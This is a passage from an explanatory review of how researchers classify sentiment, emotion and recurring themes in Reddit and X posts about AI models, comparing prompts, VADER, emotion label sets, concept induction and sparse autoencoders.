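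Rahimzadeh and colleagues based their prompt on *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024), which tested how the wording of a prompt affects labels. Atreja and colleagues varied four features: whether the prompt defined the labels, whether it asked for a label or for numerical probabilities, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or short. This gave 16 prompts for each of three tasks (toxicity, news framing and whether one tweet supports another). They used only eight for the fourth task, sentiment, because they had no definitions to add. They ran every prompt on GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small open model called Falcon-7B, and collected 362,928 labels.

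Asking for an explanation had a surprisingly large effect. The sentiment task used 2,210 movie reviews with five possible labels, from very negative to very positive. Merging the two positive labels and the two negative ones gives these shares:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5, no explanation | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5, with explanation | 18% | 54% | 27% |

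When GPT-3.5 wasn't asked for an explanation, the share of reviews it gave each of the five labels was almost right, although it labeled only 46% of the reviews correctly. When it was asked for one, its accuracy fell to 36% and the share of reviews it labeled neutral nearly tripled. But asking for an explanation raised PaLM 2's accuracy on the same reviews from 50% to 56%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on the tweet task from 60% to 64%.

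The cause is unclear. The prompts had GPT-3.5 give the label before the explanation, so it could not have used its written explanation to choose the label. The request for an explanation must have changed the answer, perhaps by making the model more cautious.

The other prompt features also had mixed effects. Asking for probabilities lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on all four tasks, with GPT-3.5 falling from 46% to 36% on sentiment. Including definitions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on news framing from 53% to 68% but made almost no difference on the tweet task. Prompts with about half the words improved all three models' accuracy on sentiment but reduced it on toxicity.

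These results only partly support the Reddit prompt. It asks for labels instead of probabilities, and labels worked better in the experiment. Its long definitions are harder to judge, because Atreja and colleagues didn't test definitions on sentiment and found that shorter prompts worked better for that task. Movie reviews are also easier to classify than posts about models, since the target is nearly always the film. The prompt's request for an explanation is the most worrying feature, because a similar request inflated the share of neutral labels in the experiment.

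The exact numbers probably don't apply to gpt-oss-120b, because the three models date from 2023 or earlier and, unlike gpt-oss-120b, don't work through a problem in text before answering. But a team could easily check for the risk by relabeling a few thousand posts without asking for an explanation and seeing whether the neutral share changes. Atreja and colleagues recommend comparing several prompts and possibly using more than one in the final analysis. For a release study, this would mean checking whether the change after a release has the same sign and roughly the same size under each prompt.

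### Two studies of DeepSeek

The choice of classifier matters when studies seem to disagree, as two studies of DeepSeek do. *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (Patel, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used VADER to classify 7,400 posts and 39,249 comments from the r/deepseek forum from January to May 2025. It found 47% of the posts positive and 24% negative. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the positive share fell by 8 percentage points and the negative share rose by 16.

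These findings could both be right, because one describes the level of sentiment and the other describes a change in it. If 50% of posts had been positive and 10% negative before the release, the same change would have left 42% positive and 26% negative. Opinion would have worsened sharply, but positive posts would still have outnumbered negative ones. Patel and colleagues couldn't measure such a change, because the forum was largely inactive before R1.

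The tools also measure different things. Patel and colleagues chose VADER because it is transparent and needs little computing power and no labelled data, but it scores a post's tone rather than its attitude toward the model. One post they give as an example of negative sentiment calls the US government corrupt and argues that if it blocks DeepSeek, then DeepSeek must be "exactly what people need". Its writer is angry with the government but favours DeepSeek. Another example, labelled neutral, describes a detailed answer that disappears before the user can read it. This post would probably be negative under the Reddit prompt because it reports a failure. A third, labelled positive, consists mostly of questions about whether AI will ever reason like humans, and would probably be neutral under that prompt.

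Patel and colleagues cleaned the text in a way that may have made VADER less accurate. They converted it to lower case and removed punctuation, which disables VADER's rules for capitals and exclamation marks and deletes emoticons. They also removed stop words, common words that supposedly carry little meaning. The standard list in their software includes "not", "but" and "very". If they ran VADER on the cleaned text with an unedited list, "DeepSeek is not good" would have become "deepseek good", with a compound score of 0.44. Mistakes like this would make the forum's posts look more positive than they were.

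Some of the disagreement could come from the samples. Patel and colleagues included every surviving post and comment in one forum, whether or not it named a model. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used only posts about a single model, and no comments. Only 59% of their DeepSeek posts came from DeepSeek's own forum, while 24% came from r/LocalLLaMA and 10% from r/ChatGPT. Their rules also exclude posts saying that DeepSeek beats a named ChatGPT model, a comparison many DeepSeek fans were keen to make in early 2025.

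The studies also cover different periods. The release study ends 25 days after R1's release, and in those weeks many users couldn't reach DeepSeek's overloaded servers. Patel and colleagues average over five months, long enough for some of that frustration to fade. The difference in period probably explains less than the other differences, because posting peaked shortly after the release, which gives those weeks a lot of weight in the five-month average.

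The published figures can't show how much each difference contributes. Running VADER and the Reddit prompt on the same posts would isolate the effect of the tool, and applying one tool to each sample and period would isolate the others. Until someone does this, the 47% is best read as a measure of how positive the forum's language was. The release study's question is more relevant to what people thought of R1, although its sample included few posts from before the release.

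### Sarcasm, slang, comparisons and other languages

Sarcasm is difficult for all three kinds of classifier. VADER scores a sarcastic "great" as positive. Patel and colleagues found that it also often marked memes and ironic jokes as negative, apparently because it scored mock insults as real ones. Reddit users sometimes add "/s" to mark sarcasm, but removing punctuation and stop words would delete the tag.

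A prompted language model has a better chance of recognising sarcasm, but the Reddit instructions discourage it from labelling sarcastic complaints as negative. The text "Truly the smartest model ever made", posted above a screenshot of a wrong answer, contains no explicit criticism. The classifier might label it positive if it reads the words literally, or neutral if it recognises a joke, and both labels miss the complaint. If people become more sarcastic after a bad release, the measured backlash will be too small.

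Slang causes a different problem, because its meaning varies between communities and changes over time. Sentibank, a collection of sentiment word lists, recommends combining VADER with a list for the field being studied. Adding "nerfed" with a negative score would correct the scores of many posts about AI, but it would wrongly lower the score of "they finally nerfed the flattery", which is praise. No single score works for "cooked", because "Claude cooked" means that it did brilliantly, "Claude is cooked" means that it is finished, and "we're cooked" after an impressive demo can mean that AI has become alarmingly good.

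Neural networks can use context to tell these apart, but only if their training data included the usage. Twitter-roBERTa's training tweets predate ChatGPT. The training data for gpt-oss-120b ends in June 2024, while the Reddit posts run to December 2025. Researchers can look for new slang by reading a sample of recent posts, then add a short glossary to the prompt, which is much easier than retraining a network.

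Comparisons show most clearly that VADER doesn't identify the target of a sentiment. "DeepSeek is better than ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is better than DeepSeek" contain the same words, so VADER gives them the same score. In the r/deepseek study, a topic of 315 comments comparing the two chatbots scored 90.9% positive. Patel and colleagues interpret this as praise for DeepSeek, and given the forum they may be right, but VADER would have produced the same figure if every commenter had preferred ChatGPT.

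The single-mention rule that Rahimzadeh and colleagues use avoids the problem. Their counts imply that at most 13% of the posts with a model mention involve more than one company, so the loss of posts is modest overall. It is larger for smaller companies whose models people mostly discuss as alternatives to ChatGPT. The other solution is to ask a separate question about each model, such as "What is the author's view of Claude?" and "What is the author's view of GPT-5?" This costs twice as much for a post that names two models, but it keeps the posts in which people explain why they switched.

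Posts in languages other than English add another source of error. VADER's word list is in English, and its included demonstration handles other languages by sending the text to an online translation service. Translation can lose slang and sarcasm before VADER scores the text. Murayama and colleagues avoided translation by using a separate classifier for each language.

A language model can apply one set of instructions to many languages, but it may be more accurate in some than in others. If it rated Chinese posts about DeepSeek as more positive than English ones, the cause could be differences in opinion or politeness, or classifier error. Researchers would need people to label a sample in each language to find out. The type of text also affects the results. Zhou and Zhou analysed Chinese user reviews of DeepSeek, and people write reviews to give a verdict, whereas many Reddit posts are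 requests for help. Even a perfect classifier would therefore label a larger share of Reddit posts as neutral.

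## Classifying emotion

Posts labeled negative can come from people who are furious about losing a model, disappointed by a model's answers or frightened for their jobs. Some researchers also sort posts by emotion to separate these reactions. The results depend heavily on which emotions they include, because a classifier can only assign the labels it is given.

### Lists of emotions

Most studies use one of three lists of emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman's list has six basic emotions: joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise. Only joy is clearly positive, so gratitude, relief and admiration all have to count as joy.

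The psychologist Robert Plutchik proposed eight basic emotions and arranged them on a wheel in opposite pairs: joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, surprise and anticipation. In his model, anticipation combines with joy to make optimism, with trust to make hope, and with fear to make anxiety. Fear and surprise make awe.

*Mapping Technological Futures* (Skórski, Landowska and Rajda, 2025) used these blends to study about 1.5 million posts on X by some 400 technology influencers. For each topic, it calculated hope as anticipation plus trust, and anxiety as anticipation plus fear. It reports that hope outweighed anxiety. But anticipation cancels out when the two sums are compared, so the finding only means that the classifier detected more trust than fear. Adding the scores also gives a topic with a lot of anticipation and no fear a high anxiety score.

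*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) has the longest list, with 27 emotions plus neutral, which people used to label 58,009 Reddit comments. The paper classes 12 of the emotions as positive, 11 as negative and four (confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise) as ambiguous. The list separates anger from annoyance and joy from gratitude, but it doesn't include awe.

Demszky and colleagues also provide a way to convert their labels to Ekman's, which turns all 12 positive emotions into joy and all four ambiguous ones into surprise. The label for "When does GPT-5 come out?" therefore changes from curiosity to surprise. A team that used the conversion could report widespread surprise when people were mostly asking questions.

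### From a post to emotion scores

An emotion classifier usually starts by giving a post a raw score for each emotion. A one-label classifier turns these into probabilities that add up to 1 and picks the highest. A many-label classifier turns each score into its own probability and assigns every emotion above a threshold, often 0.5:

one-label probability = e^score ÷ (sum of e^score for all emotions)

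many-label probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score)

Take the invented post "GPT-5 just did a week of my work in ten minutes. Amazing, and terrifying." Suppose that a classifier gives it these raw scores and that all other emotions score too low to matter:

| Emotion on the long list | Raw score | One-label probability | Many-label probability | Ekman's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1.0 | 40% | 73% | Fear |
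| Admiration | 0.7 | 30% | 67% | Joy |
| Excitement | 0.3 | 20% | 57% | Joy |
| Surprise | −0.4 | 10% | 40% | Surprise |

If each post gets only one label, this post is labeled fear on the long list. Ekman's list combines admiration and excitement into joy, which totals 50%, so the post is labeled joy. A multi-label classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would assign fear, admiration and excitement on the long list, or fear and joy on Ekman's list.

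The choice also affects charts. If each post gets one label, the shares add up to 100%, so a rise in one emotion's share lowers the combined share of the others. If a post can get several labels, the shares can add up to well over 100%, and all of them can rise at once.

Long lists of emotions are harder to apply accurately. Demszky and colleagues trained BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, on some of their comments and tested it on others. Its average F1 score was 0.46 on the full list, 0.64 on Ekman's emotions plus neutral, and 0.69 when the only options were positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. *Emo Pillars*, a 2025 paper, reports some progress, with an F1 of 0.54 on the full list for its best model.

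The average hides large differences between emotions. Dividing sensitivity by precision gives the number of comments BERT labelled with an emotion for each one that people did:

| Emotion | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | BERT's labels per 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 120 |
| Fear | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 185 |
| Surprise | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Excitement | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 200 |
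| Relief | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 18 |

Gratitude is easy to classify because people nearly always write "thanks" when they express it. Fear is harder. When BERT labeled a post as fear, it was wrong more often than right, and it used the label almost twice as often as people did. With a higher threshold for applying the label, BERT would overcount less but miss more posts that do express fear.

BERT got no grief labels right, probably because it had so few examples to learn from. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 12,823 neutral comments and only 39 expressing grief among the training comments with a single label. A chart of a rare emotion made with such a classifier would be almost useless.

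### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

All these scores treat readers' labels as correct. Demszky and colleagues asked their raters, native English speakers in India, which emotions each comment's writer expressed. The raters saw neither the writer's name nor the forum. Their labels therefore record the emotion a stranger perceives in a text, which may differ from the one the writer meant to express or the one the writer felt.

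Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured how much readers and writers differ on the emotions in a post. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States and asked each for five to 15 of their own posts from the past year. The participants labeled each of their posts with every emotion they believed it expressed, using the 27 emotions plus neutral. Of the 729 usable posts, 44% contained only text and the rest included images.

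Six other people then labelled screenshots of each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got the same screenshots and nearly the same instructions. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels. These are averages that give each label equal weight:

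| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than people because they found more of the emotions that authors had chosen. The models' labels were no more likely to be right than those of people similar to the author. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race improved their labels only slightly.

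Realization, relief and neutral had the lowest F1 scores for both people and models. Authors labeled 6.3% of their own posts as neutral, while the models' majority vote labeled only 0.1% as neutral. Anger, love and sadness were among the easier emotions to identify. People similar to the author matched or outperformed the models on sadness, grief and curiosity.

Confusing similar emotions explains only part of the gap. When Li and colleagues merged the list into seven broad groups, the models' F1 rose to 0.54 and that of similar people to 0.47. Many of the worst mismatches came from Reddit discussions where the annotators couldn't see the rest of the conversation. Some authors may also have answered carelessly, since the researchers found no justification in the post for 9.2% of the authors' labels. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but they would still lack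 any context that isn't in the post.

Li and colleagues asked what each post expressed, not what its author felt, but they present their results as evidence about authors' private states. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked both questions. They collected 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland, along with the event behind each post. In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the author felt differed from the main one they expressed. The figure was 2% for posts expressing joy and 15% for those expressing disgust.

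Three readers then guessed the answers for 1,440 of these posts. Bagdon and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.57 when they compared the readers' guesses with each other, but only 0.47 when they compared them with the post writers' own answers. Agreement among annotators can therefore make emotion labels look more accurate than they are. Surprise was the hardest emotion for readers, with an F1 of 0.35.

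Readers classified emotions much better when they understood what had happened. Their F1 was 0.34 for the quarter of posts where their description of the event least resembled the author's, and 0.61 for the quarter where it was closest. In release studies, the event is often something an outsider wouldn't know about, such as a new usage limit. A classifier trained before GPT-5 came out may lack information about the event that prompted a post about the model, so its error rate could change just when researchers want to make a comparison.

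Research on speech suggests that some parts of a feeling are easier to detect than others. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models could predict speakers' ratings of their own feelings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, most models scored around 0.3 for how positive the speaker felt in unscripted monologues, but close to 0 for how calm or excited. One of them, a smaller version of the gpt-oss model used on the Reddit posts, scored 0.34 and 0.04 from transcripts alone. Its score for positivity rose to 0.8 on the monologues it rated most personally important to the speaker. A post about losing a job to AI may therefore reveal more about its author's feelings than a passing remark about a benchmark.

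### Emotion words after ChatGPT's launch

Williams and Burnap (2025), in *The Emotional Landscape of Technological Innovation*, used a much simpler method on a much larger collection. They combined ten public datasets to get 5,262,428 tweets about ChatGPT and related models from 30 November 2022 to 14 May 2023. They searched the tweets for 1,532 emotion terms from the WordNet-Affect word list and grouped the matches into 33 categories.

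Only 1,055,737 tweets, or 20.1%, contained any of the terms, and the researchers dropped the rest, so the result covers only people who name emotions. Someone who writes "I've been up all night playing with this thing" is probably excited, but the method would discard the tweet.

Among the tweets with emotion words, surprise and enjoyment rose a few days after ChatGPT's launch. Anxiety stayed prominent throughout. Fear was less common but also rose soon after the launch. Williams and Burnap suggest that people were surprised when they tried ChatGPT, and became afraid as they started to face what it could do and what that might mean.

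The researchers' own examples show that emotion words don't always reflect the writer's feelings. The method counts a tweet saying that ChatGPT "gives a sad practical answer" as sadness, although the writer is describing the answer. It counts another tweet as anxiety because it reports that a new plagiarism detector has academics worried, although the writer may not be. Matching words also ignores negation, so "I'm not worried" would count as anxiety too. The researchers didn't compare the labels with human judgments, so nobody knows how common such errors are.

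The collection's ten datasets used different keywords and covered different dates, and one supplied 98,759 tweets from just four days in March 2023. Emotions could therefore seem to change simply because a dataset began or ended. The sizes listed for the ten datasets add up to exactly 5,262,428, which is also the total the paper gives after removing retweets and duplicates. Either the listed sizes were counted after this cleaning, or the cleaning removed nothing and many tweets may be counted twice.

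The paper also gives the busiest day's total as 9,171 tweets. Even at that rate, 167 days would produce only about 1.5 million. The 9,171 may count only tweets with emotion words, which average about 6,300 a day. Despite these discrepancies, the early rise in surprise is still plausible, but the daily changes are too uncertain to support much more.

### Optimism about health AI

*Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era* (2026) reports both sentiment and emotion, so it helps show how the two can disagree. The researchers collected 786,750 English-language posts from X, dated January to early December 2023, that mentioned AI and health. After they removed duplicates, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 388,009 posts for sentiment toward AI. The researchers filtered the collection further and had Emollama-7b, an open model trained to recognise emotions, label 268,347 posts. The model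 could assign each post any number of 11 emotions, or none.

| Sentiment toward AI | Share of posts | Emotion label | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 65.26% | Optimism | 83.62% |
| Neutral | 25.29% | Anticipation | 61.60% |
| Negative | 9.45% | No emotion | Under 1% |

If sentiment was similar in the smaller set, at least 18% of posts were optimistic without being positive toward AI. About a quarter were neutral toward AI, but almost all expressed some emotion.

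Part of the reason is that the two models were given different tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the attitude toward AI, while Emollama was instructed to identify the writer's mental state, whatever its target. For example, "I'm hopeful we'll cure this disease, but AI diagnosis is a distraction" expresses optimism about a cure but a negative attitude toward AI. Conversely, people who were sad when OpenAI removed GPT-4o were usually favourable toward that model.

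The kind of post also matters. Many posts were advertisements or announcements, and Emollama detected optimism in 98% of posts on the technology industry. An advertisement may well sound optimistic without revealing how anyone feels. The rules for the Reddit release study would classify marketing language alone as neutral.

Some of the disagreement could be error. The researchers required an F1 of at least 0.60 against human labels before using a prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.71 on sentiment and between 0.61 and 0.70 on six narrower attitudes, such as whether AI is safe or trustworthy, with 150 test posts for each. GPT-4 scored higher on all seven, but they chose the cheaper model. They didn't test the emotion labels this way, relying instead on an earlier benchmark in which Emollama outperformed GPT-4.

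The 84% figure is therefore less reliable than the 65% figure. Skórski and colleagues don't consider optimism an emotion, and they discarded that label when their own classifier produced it. Some of the rarer labels are more informative because they vary by topic. Disgust was more common than optimism in posts about whether AI serves human values, and just over half the posts about AI taking over contained anger.

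Researchers could examine such disagreements by reporting emotions separately for favourable, unfavourable and neutral posts. A rise in fear would mean something different among people who praise a model than among people who want it withdrawn.

### The claim that reactions follow stages

In *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truong (2025) argues that the public went through something like grief after ChatGPT's launch. The idea comes from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, who described how terminally ill patients move from denial to acceptance. Managers later adapted her stages to describe how employees react to change.

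Truong collected tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, Bing AI or Microsoft's Copilot and scored them with EmoRoBERTa, a classifier that uses the 27 emotions plus neutral. The paper gives the month in which each emotion peaked and assigns the emotion to a stage:

| Stage | Emotions | Peak month |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Surprise, joy, admiration, pride | 1 |
| Denial | Disgust, embarrassment, fear, relief | 1 |
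| Frustration | Annoyance, anger, nervousness, confusion | 2 or 3 |
| Sadness | Sadness, disappointment, disapproval, grief | 3 |
| Decision | Gratitude, excitement, curiosity, realization | 3 |
| Experiment | Love, optimism, remorse, desire | 4 |
| Integration | Amusement, neutral, approval, caring | 4 or 5 |

The stages appear in nearly the right order, although the theory puts experiment before decision. But the emotions seem to have been fitted to the stages. Each of the seven stages has exactly four labels, and the assignments follow the peak months more closely than the meanings of the words. It is hard to see why relief belongs to denial or remorse to experimentation. Almost any 28 curves, including ones from tweets about a football tournament or a new phone, would produce a similar table if someone sorted them by peak and divided the list into seven.

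A fair test would assign emotions to stages before looking at the data, then run the same analysis on unrelated topics. Truong did not include a comparison topic. The trends in the paper also fit the theory poorly. If people were coming to accept AI, fear and disgust should fall and approval should rise, but fear and disgust trend upward and approval has one of the steepest downward trends. The paper also reports a rise in confusion in its text but a fall of the same size in its table.

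The neutral score rose fastest, which Truong interprets as acceptance. But the paper describes adding up each day's emotion scores without dividing by the number of tweets, so more tweets would raise the neutral total even if nobody's feelings changed. Even a rising neutral share could come from companies and news accounts posting more links. And since the analysis doesn't follow individual users, it can't show that anyone moved from one stage to the next.

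Truong makes a similar argument about tone, measured with VADER. The average score peaked at about 0.37 around day 30, fell to 0.24 and settled near 0.27. Truong matches this to the Gartner Hype Cycle, a popular model in which excitement about a technology peaks, collapses and partly recovers. But day 30 was 30 December 2022, and tweets asking ChatGPT for festive poems or wishing people a happy new year would also raise the average score, which would then drop after the holidays.

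What remains is more modest. Surprise peaked in the first month and then fell steeply, as it would with almost any novelty.

### Fear, awe and surprise

The emotions that matter most when a model becomes more capable are often the hardest to separate. Someone who watches a model finish a week's work in ten minutes may be impressed, frightened and astonished at once. "Awe" describes this reaction well, but it isn't on Ekman's list, the long list or the 11-emotion list used in the health study. A classifier using one of these lists has to label it as fear, surprise, admiration or joy.

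The vocabulary people use makes emotion harder to classify. Demszky and colleagues found that "scary" and "terrifying" were among the words most closely tied to fear, "amazing" and "awesome" to admiration, and "wow" to both surprise and excitement. People who write about AI mix these words freely. For example, they usually mean "scary good" as praise.

Surprise has the added problem that it can be pleasant or unpleasant. "Wow, GPT-5 solved it" and "Wow, GPT-5 can't count" both express surprise, but one is praise and the other a complaint, so a rise in surprise after a release doesn't show whether people liked the model. The label can also be rare. It appeared in under 1% of the health posts, even though AI progressed rapidly in 2023. Those posts may have contained little surprise, or Emollama may have labelled it as something else.

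Researchers can reduce confusion between awe and fear by adding awe to the list of emotions, defining it in the prompt and allowing several labels per post. They can also record what the author fears. "GPT-5 is terrifyingly good" and "GPT-5 will cost me my job" may both be labeled as fear, but only the second mentions a harm the author expects.

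## Finding themes and reported behaviour

The share of negative posts can stay almost the same even when the topics of discussion change. Rahimzadeh and colleagues tracked both after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models barely changed, but the share describing a gap between what users expected and what the model could do rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest increase for any theme in their data.

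Sentiment shares also leave out what people do. Someone who calls GPT-5 terrible may have cancelled their subscription or may still use it every day.

Both of the large Reddit studies used software to propose themes, because a list written in advance would contain only what the researchers had thought of. Few people in 2022, for example, would have included mourning for a retired chatbot. A language model then decided which posts fit the themes.

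### Concept induction

Older topic-modelling programs mostly group texts that use similar words, and leave researchers to work out what each group means. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a set of misogynistic posts. BERTopic, a popular program, returned the keywords "women, power, female", while the paper's own program, LLooM, returned themes such as "Dismissal of women's concerns". LLooM works in five steps, shown here with an invented post: "I pay for Plus and GPT-5 still cuts me off after an hour. It also forgets what we agreed at the start."

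1. **Extract.** A language model copies out the quotes that bear on a phrase the researcher supplies. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used "How users perceive and use LLMs", so both sentences would probably survive.
2. **Summarise.** The model turns the quotes into short bullet points, such as "Paying user hits limit within an hour" and "Model forgets instructions from earlier in chat".
3. **Cluster.** Another model converts each bullet point into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then groups the bullet points. It handles them separately from their posts, so one post can contribute to several groups.
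4. **Name.** A language model looks for patterns in each group and gives each pattern a short name and a yes-or-no question. The first bullet point might end up under "Pricing & Limits", whose question asks whether the user discusses usage limits, prices or value for money.
5. **Score.** The model rates how well each post fits each question, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In their comparison with BERTopic, Lam and colleagues counted only "strongly agree" as a match. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also counted "agree", which produces larger shares.

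Lam and colleagues ran LLooM on samples of up to 200 texts. Scoring accounted for about 80% of the cost, which is a problem for much larger datasets. Rahimzadeh and colleagues divided their 363,000 posts into 365 batches of about 1,000 and generated concepts for each batch separately, which produced 4,979 concepts. They reduced these to 236 by automatically merging concepts with identical names and having a language model look for duplicates among the rest, such as "Creative Collaborator" and "Creative Partner".

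The researchers rated each post only on the concepts from its own batch, about 13 per post. This took 4.6 million ratings, compared with about 86 million if they had rated every post on all 236 concepts. About half the posts matched two to five concepts, and 20.6% matched none.

This shortcut makes the shares hard to compare. For example, the model proposed a concept named exactly "Trust & Reliability" in 96 of the 365 batches. A post could not get that label, however well it fitted, if its batch lacked the concept or a duplicate of it. This would affect the periods before and after a release about equally if every batch contained a random mix of dates. But if the batches followed posting order, a theme could seem to appear after a release just because the model happened to propose it for a later batch.

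Some of the results look like the second case. "Coding Productivity" went from 0% of posts before the release of Claude 4 to 5.6% afterwards. The 0% is hard to believe, because when the researchers read 100 of the 1,058 posts from the earlier window, 13 mentioned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Coding probably did become a bigger topic, though, since Claude Code became generally available with Claude 4.

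The merged list also still contains near-duplicates, including "Expectation Gap", "Expectation Mismatch", "Expectation vs Reality" and "Feature Expectation Gap". Some questions are oddly specific. The one for "Performance Praise" asks about praise for Gemini, so read strictly, it would exclude praise for Claude.

Near-duplicate concepts matter because one complaint can move between them. Anthropic announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before it released Claude 4.1 and introduced them about three weeks after the release. The share of posts under "Pricing & Limits" fell from 12.2% before the release to 6.1% after it, but when Rahimzadeh and colleagues read a sample of the posts, they found the same complaint under other names. These included "Inconsistent Behavior Frustration", which rose by 6.1 points, and "Expectation Mismatch", which rose from zero to 4.5%. Their explanation is that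 people first complained about the announcement and later about losing access in the middle of a task. That may be right, but a different set of concepts in the later batches could also produce this pattern.

Rating every post around a release against the full list would settle the question. For Claude 4, this would take just under a million ratings, about a fifth of the number the researchers had already run.

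### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Dai and colleagues started from embeddings of whole posts, title included, and used a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in them. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a simplified version. A sparse one has to do so using only a few items from a fixed list. Here the list had 128 items, called features, and the network could use four of them for each post. Training adjusts the features to reduce the error in the rebuilt embeddings:

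error = Σ‖X − X̂‖² ÷ Σ‖X − X̄‖²

X is a post's embedding, X̂ is the rebuilt version and X̄ is the average embedding of all the posts. An error of 0 means the network rebuilds every embedding perfectly, and an error of 1 means it does no better than using the average every time. The network can use only four features per post, so its error is lowest when each feature matches something that recurs in many posts, such as login problems or role-playing games.

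The researchers gave more weight to posts with high scores or many comments, so themes that drew a reaction were more likely to get a feature.

The trained network provides only numbers, so the researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to name the features. For each feature, they showed the model some posts in which the feature was strong and some in which it was absent, and asked what set the first group apart. They kept the best of three suggestions. They then dropped 42 features that were generic, very rare, or about image generation or product releases, which left 86.

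Finally, gpt-4.1-mini judged three times whether each post fitted each of the 86 descriptions, and the majority answer was used. That comes to about 35 million judgements. The limit of four features applied only to the discovery stage, so a post could have more than four labels.

Majority voting corrects random errors better than repeated misreadings. If each of three judgements had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. But if the model misreads the same posts each time, the error rate stays at 10%. The three votes here came from one model with one prompt, so the second case is probably closer to the truth.

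The themes don't seem to depend much on the autoencoder. Dai and colleagues also tried two older methods. Of the 128 features, 83 had one-to-one matches under k-means clustering and 76 under principal component analysis. The older methods split or merged most of the others. The therapy theme appeared under all three methods.

### What each method can miss

| | Concept induction (Reddit release study) | Sparse autoencoder (r/ChatGPT study) |
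|---|---|---|
| Source of the themes | Summaries of quotes, about 1,000 posts at a time | Embeddings of all posts together |
| Themes kept | 236 | 86 |
| Themes checked for each post | About 13 | All 86, three times each |
| Likely to miss | Posts whose batch lacked the right concept | Themes too rare to get a feature |
| Typical confusion | One complaint under several names | Several subjects under one name |

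The r/ChatGPT study's method is safer than concept induction for tracking changes, because it applied the same questions to every post. Concept induction should be better at finding small points in long posts, because it splits each post into pieces first, whereas an embedding of a whole post may barely reflect a last line like "anyway, I've cancelled". But LLooM, the concept induction tool, doesn't check that the quotes are exact or the summaries accurate, and Lam and colleagues warn that its results vary between runs.

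The posts behind a label can change over time, even when the question stays fixed. One feature in the r/ChatGPT study covers posts that use the word "bot" or "chatbot". Between January 2023 and November 2025, the share of these posts about building chatbots fell from 17% to 9%, while the share about chatbots' psychological effects rose from 1% to 24%. Dai and colleagues found this by training a second, much smaller autoencoder on the posts within the feature.

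Both methods tend to find common or distinctive themes, which aren't always the ones a researcher needs. For example, none of the 128 features in the r/ChatGPT study is about cancelling a subscription. Posts about cancelling are probably spread across the features for pricing and frustration with updates. Researchers who already know what they want to count can skip the discovery stage and write their own yes-or-no question.

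### Three years of r/ChatGPT

Dai and colleagues describe most of the changes on r/ChatGPT as "domestication", a term from research on how new technologies become part of everyday life. These are some of the shares behind that description:

| Theme | January 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about future AI | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
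| Organising or searching old chats | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Memory features and saved data | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% |

People wrote less about what ChatGPT was or might become and more about problems that arise after months of use, such as being unable to find an old conversation.

Requests for help changed in a similar way. Dai and colleagues sorted 5,568 of them with another small autoencoder. Posts asking how to use ChatGPT or asking for guidance fell from 61% of help requests in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while posts saying it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Dai and colleagues conclude that users had developed firmer expectations, and doubt a lack of beginners explains the change, since ChatGPT's user base was still growing.

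Most of this change came from a fall in how-to questions, from about 2.3% of all the forum's posts to 0.7%. Reports of something not working rose from about 0.6% to 0.9%, and help requests of all kinds fell from 3.7% to 2.8%. The forum averaged about 155 help requests a month, so the monthly percentages rest on small numbers. The share of help requests that fitted none of the categories also grew, from 22% to 37%. The direction of the change is still fairly clear, because the unclassified requests probably don't include enough how-to questions to account for the fall.

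The other main finding is that posts about emotional use became more common. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the forum in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began rising around the release of GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues show that automated monitoring could have flagged the growth in therapy posts by October 2024.

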